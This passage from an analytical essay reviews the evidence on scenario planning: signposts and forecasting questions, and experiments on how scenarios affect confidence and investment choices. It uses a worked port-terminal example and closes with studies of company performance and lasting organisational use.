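The approach works only if forecasters are accurate on the short-term questions and those questions are informative about the scenario. The evidence for accuracy is much stronger. In a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team outperformed its competitors on hundreds of geopolitical questions, most of which had answers within about a year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology began testing question clusters in 2020 on Foretell, a public forecasting platform. The center could score the individual forecasts within months, but nobody can yet score a scenario set many years ahead.

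A trial in 2024 tested whether some questions are more informative than others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 21 specialists in artificial intelligence and three outstanding forecasters what would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and drew 75 questions from their answers. Eight forecasters then estimated the risk of extinction given each possible answer to a question. On average, the questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. So it seems worth asking specialists what would change their minds, rather than picking questions from the news. But the trial measured how much the answers would change the eight forecasters' estimates, not whether the estimates would become more accurate. Neither trial examined whether anyone made better decisions.

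### Too many signs, and signs of one story

A team that can write questions easily may write too many. Bain describes a chemical company with more than a dozen signposts, from governments' promises to cut carbon dioxide to the technologies that venture capitalists were funding. Suppose the port had twelve signposts for scenario C, each with a 20 per cent chance of appearing even if C was not coming. If they were independent, there would be a 93 per cent chance of at least one appearing. A manager who wanted the methanol terminal could almost always cite a signpost to the board as evidence for building it.

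Waiting for several signposts to appear together would solve this if the signposts were independent. If each also had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in C, at least six of the twelve would appear in almost every case of C and in only 2 per cent of other cases. But signposts are rarely independent. Ship orders, hiring at shipyards and newspaper articles about methanol may all result from one large order, in which case the three signposts provide little more information than one. The planners would learn more from a signpost with a separate cause, such as the regulator's draft rule.

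Even a short list of signposts is of little use if managers can fit every event to the story they prefer. In 2008 Shell published two energy scenarios. In *Scramble*, countries compete for supplies and put off difficult choices, while in *Blueprints* new coalitions cut emissions sooner. Shell broke with its tradition of neutrality by saying that it preferred *Blueprints*. Shell's *Signals & Signposts* (2011) looked for signs of each scenario. It concluded that the climate summits in Copenhagen and Cancún could be read either way, as countries protecting narrow interests or as the start of a coalition for feasible progress. The summits were easy to observe, but nobody had established beforehand what result would count against either scenario. Shell's planners also reported that the world was changing more slowly than in *Blueprints*, so they did not simply find what they hoped for.

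The port's planners should write down in advance how likely each signpost is in every scenario, so that someone who supports the terminal cannot later decide that a carrier's vague statement was what everyone had been waiting for. They should also set a date on which the absence of a signpost counts as evidence, because otherwise the commercial director could report every quarter that expected orders were merely late. If the carriers have not ordered twenty methanol ships by the end of 2029, the probability of C should fall to 11 per cent, and the board should let the lease lapse unless it has learned something else in the meantime.

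## What studies show about scenarios and decisions

The port's board will eventually see how its decision to build the methanol terminal or let the lease lapse turned out, but it won't know whether specific scenarios helped, because it can't make the decision again with vaguer ones. Researchers can come closer to an answer by giving comparable groups the same decision and scenarios that differ in detail.

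### What a decisive test would vary

Suppose researchers asked many boards whether to dredge the port's channel. They would randomly give each board one of four sets of scenarios, wide or narrow in scope and with little or much detail. Every board would also get the same facts about trade, fuel and the rival port. Otherwise, a board with detailed scenarios might choose better only because it knew more. Since a good decision can turn out badly, the researchers would judge each choice by its average result over many simulated futures.

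The test would have to be large. Suppose 50 per cent of boards with general scenarios choose the best move, and 65 per cent of boards with specific ones do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 170 boards in each group. Few researchers can recruit 340 boards, so most use students.

Nobody appears to have published such a test, and there are few experiments of any kind on scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, still called experiments on scenario planning "extremely rare". One reason is that many management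 scholars think a laboratory removes the complexity that makes organisations behave as they do. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that medical researchers test a drug and a social treatment separately even when they expect the two to work best together.

### Confidence

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures for a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin or market share, and to put a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. But he had no control group, and people may widen a range simply because they think about the question twice. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek ran a study with a control group, in which psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead. Those who read one or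 more scenarios became more confident.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios might use one bias to correct another. Where overconfidence had made people's range of expected outcomes too narrow, the conjunction fallacy could widen it by making extreme outcomes seem more likely. If he were right, planners would have a reason to keep the details that inflate probabilities. He did not test this explanation directly, as Derbyshire (2023) acknowledged in a reply to him. Derbyshire and colleagues report that a similar experiment of their own did not reproduce his results.

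Phadnis and colleagues also found no general change in confidence among experts. They ran day-long workshops for three American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next thirty years. The experts included heads of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. Each group read a detailed narrative, watched a video, discussed what its scenario meant for the region and rated the investments. The groups then compared their results.

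At an ocean port, experts judged 15 investments before and after the whole exercise, and 198 of their 285 judgements changed. Their average confidence was 81.1 per cent before and 81.4 per cent after, because increases and decreases cancelled out. At a state transport department, experts were "highly certain" of 158 out of 343 judgements before the workshop and 157 after it.

These figures measure confidence in a recommendation, while Schoemaker's measured the width of a numerical range, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, they make it hard to claim that scenarios reliably correct overconfidence. None of these experiments compared general with specific scenarios, so they are evidence only about the effect of using scenarios at all.

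### Choices

The port workshop also showed that after experts had worked with one scenario, their changes of opinion tended to follow their group's conclusions. When experts changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. For investments the group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent. Experts may partly have been staying consistent with the conclusions they had just helped to reach, but the pattern is still a reason not to give a board only one scenario. In experiments on demand for mobile phones, described in the review *Forecasting*, people who read an optimistic scenario likewise made larger changes to a computer's forecast.

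At the third agency, a federal one, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from border crossings to ocean ports. The least flexible way was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was just to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure. Each column of the table covers 351 recommendations.

| Way of investing | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
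|---|---|---|
| 1. Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is some of the best evidence that scenarios can lead experienced people to prefer options like the port's lease, but it is limited. The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and the statistical test treated 351 answers from 27 people as if they were independent. The experts did not have to live with the consequences of their recommendations, and half of those recommendations stayed at the least flexible level. Schoemaker and Phadnis make the shift sound more complete when they write that scenarios led senior transport experts from immediate large projects towards flexible approaches.

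The workshops offer a little evidence on scope. The project team wrote one set of four freight scenarios and used three or four of them at each agency. A shared set can therefore change opinions about particular roads and terminals, at least when experts spend hours working out what it means for their region. But no group received scenarios written for its own region, which might have changed more minds or taken less time. Wilkinson and Kupers's interviews at Shell, which supported focused scenarios, are more directly relevant to scope, although they were not an experiment.

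Three laboratory studies looked at choices more closely. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for *framing bias*, in which a choice depends on how the options are worded. For example, a board might approve a plan described as keeping 60 of every 100 ship calls but reject the same plan described as losing 40. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have worked through an elaborate exercise may well feel that they decided better.

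*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Those given scenarios explored much the same options as those given forecasts, but more often chose a *robust* strategy, one that performs well over the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

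A robust choice can be worth less on average than a riskier one. If the port's board knew that scenario A was 80 per cent likely and B and C 10 per cent each, dredging would be worth €49 million on average and the yard software €11 million. A board that could afford only one of them, and could bear a €60 million loss, would give up €38 million on average by choosing the software. Scenarios would help it avoid the worst outcome, but not get the best average result.

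*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) describes a strategy game in which the clearly better choice was to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, which is a concern because successful companies may need it most. Because the game rewarded switching, it cannot show whether scenarios would also make managers abandon a strategy that still works.

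Meissner and Wulf, Gong and colleagues, and Healey and Hodgkinson all compared scenarios with something else, but none of them varied how specific the scenarios were.

### The few tests of detail

In Phadnis and colleagues' study at the port, experts who were certain of a judgement beforehand changed it only 37 per cent of the time after working with one scenario, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. The researchers suggested that scenarios may need to be "highly elaborate", with convincing reasons for how events unfold, to influence senior executives who know their industry well, but they did not test this.

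Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the forces that might affect Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. Some diagrams were simple, while others had more forces and causal links. Participants saw the current figure, then gave high and low values for the coming months. The researchers asked some for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and others for "probable" ones. The table gives the average gap between the high and low estimates of the median house price, which was £264,244 when the exercise began.

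| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |

The researchers had expected complex diagrams to widen the range, but the effect was not statistically significant for either house prices or Covid-19 deaths. Replacing "plausible" with "surprising" made much more difference, roughly doubling the range people gave, while "plausible" and "probable" produced fairly similar answers. Scenario planners ask for plausible futures partly so that people will think beyond probable ones, but this experiment suggests that the word "plausible" has little of that effect.

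The experiment is weak evidence that causal detail makes no difference. Participants saw boxes and arrows rather than stories, and most had no special knowledge of either subject. Their estimates of Covid-19 deaths varied enormously, which could have hidden a real effect. They also made no decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether the method improves them. A wider range of estimates is an improvement only if the original range was too narrow. The port's planners could still copy the easy part of the method by asking the board for a surprisingly high and a surprisingly low number of ship calls before adding anything to the story.

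*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on numerical detail in scenario discovery, the computer search for conditions in which a plan fails. The software can combine several uncertain factors into one, which can make a scenario both simpler and more accurate. The experiments tested whether users liked such scenarios. Users liked them, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in kind. For example, a planner could easily understand a single measure that combined the prices of methanol and diesel, but not one that combined the price of methanol with the depth of the rival's berth.

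Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios built with qualitative and quantitative methods. The experts found the qualitative ones easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the quantitative ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. This supports starting with qualitative scenarios and adding numbers when the board has options to compare. However, these findings are based on the experts' opinions about what would help them, and the interviews did not measure how well they chose.

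Research on intelligence analysis has concentrated on the scenarios themselves rather than the decisions people make with them. In 2022 Mandeep Dhami and two colleagues trained people in the *cone of plausibility*, a technique analysts use to project possible futures from present conditions. The participants wrote about what might happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. They produced three scenarios on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were more likely to be good on coherence than on completeness, plausibility, relevance or transparency. The first scenarios people wrote were more relevant and transparent than later ones. The study offers only indirect evidence about how much detail planning needs, because nobody used the scenarios to make a decision. It suggests that a team should check its last scenario more carefully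 than its first, and should not assume that a coherent story is complete.

### Imagining that it has already happened

A planner can ask a port's staff why the largest ships might leave, or tell them it is 2036 and the ships have left, then ask why. Psychologists call the second approach *prospective hindsight*. It places the event in the past and also treats it as certain. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested the effects of these two changes separately.

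People wrote much more about an event when it was presented as certain, and more of their reasons were specific episodes. Changing when the event happened had little effect. In the port's case, a general reason would be that the rival has deeper water, and an episode would be that three carriers signed contracts with it in 2030. So planners can probably get a fuller causal chain by stating the outcome as a fact. Doing so may also make the outcome seem more likely afterwards, as exploring scenarios did for Tetlock's experts.

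It is less clear that prospective hindsight makes the reasons better, because the 1989 experiments compared the length and type of explanations, not whether they proved correct. The psychologist Gary Klein nevertheless wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that it improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 per cent, and many management writers have repeated the figure. More reasons give a team more to check, and some of them may be wrong.

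Klein's own technique, the *premortem*, applies the idea to plans. Before a project starts, each member of the team imagines that it has failed and writes down why. In 2010 he, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing arguments for and against. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. That helps if the plan is bad, but a premortem could also reduce confidence in a good one. The study doesn't show whether people choose better plans after imagining a definite failure, which is a very specific kind of scenario.

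### Company performance

If scenarios improve decisions, companies that use them might eventually earn more, but studies disagree on whether they do. In *Scenarios in the strategy process*, Tiberius contrasts two exploratory studies by Phelps and colleagues, which linked scenario planning to better financial results, with work by Augier and colleagues, which found no evidence of a long-term link.

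In a 2018 study, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared how well large companies had prepared for the future in 2008 with their performance in 2015. They measured preparedness by comparing the maturity of a company's foresight work with how much foresight its environment required. Well-prepared companies were on average more profitable and grew more in market value. The later profits could not have caused the earlier preparedness, but being well run in 2008 may have led to both.

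Comparing the returns of companies that use scenarios with those of companies that don't can be misleading. Suppose 100 well-managed companies earn a 12 per cent return and 100 badly managed ones earn 6 per cent, and scenarios have no effect on either. If 60 of the well-managed companies and 20 of the badly managed ones use scenarios, the users earn 10.5 per cent on average and the non-users 8 per cent. The gap of 2.5 percentage points arises only because more of the users are well managed.

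Companies that use scenarios differ systematically from those that do not. In a survey cited by Phadnis and colleagues, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios by 1981, and those with longer planning horizons used them more. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as size or industry, but good management is hard to measure. Rohrbeck and Kum also assessed foresight as a whole, which includes watching for new technologies and passing on what people learn. Even if foresight had a real effect, their study would not show that scenarios caused it. Company studies of this kind also do not show whether scenarios should be broad or specific.

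### Lasting use

Most experiments last a day or less, while an organisation may need to use its scenarios for years. The evidence on what keeps scenarios in use comes mainly from case studies. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American transport company whose managers held lively discussions about electric trucks but did not want to present their scenarios to top executives. One engineer explained, "We are trained to argue our case with evidence and data". Extra detail would probably not have reassured him unless it included evidence for the causes the scenarios described.

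At a city water utility, planners wrote varied scenarios about supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed a new scenario exercise ten years later, few people were interested. By contrast, a chemical producer that the article calls Alchemy used its scenarios to make decisions. Around 2011 it tested its supply-chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios and gave priority to initiatives that could succeed in several. By mid-2014 those initiatives had advanced smoothly, and the company was suspending initiatives that suited only one scenario.

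Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend combining scenarios with flexible strategies, regular monitoring, an organisation that can change quickly, good decision-making and strong leadership. For example, the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts review about 100 signals each quarter and choose 20 to 30 for debate. The experts noticed early that businesses were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods, and the agency adjusted its plans. Schoemaker and Phadnis advise starting with broad scenarios and refining them later for tactical or operational decisions. They base this advice on experience and cases, several of which they know first-hand, so their evidence can't show which practice matters most.

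*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviews beforehand can help planners find out whether an organisation is likely to listen. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or pass responsibility to someone else. Planners should also be careful about what they show people at the start. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies in which showing managers, executives and postgraduates biased accounts of the business environment beforehand greatly changed the scenarios they developed.

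In their introduction to *California Management Review*'s 2026 special issue, Chermack and colleagues refer to the "proven advantages" of scenario planning. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that it counters biases as mixed, which is closer to what the experiments found. None of the issue's four articles compares general with specific scenarios. One argues for more numerical detail. It combines scenarios with game theory and option valuation, and works through an airport expansion and a mining acquisition. These examples show how to do the calculation, but they do not show that companies that use it make better investments.

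The issue also shows that organisations can keep producing scenarios without using them. Only some of the 24 Australian companies in its study of climate scenarios could point to concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Companies often hired consultants to do the work, so their own managers may have learned less from it. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, staff kept using the vocabulary of the scenarios their leaders had rejected, and the centre later created the post of chief technologist.
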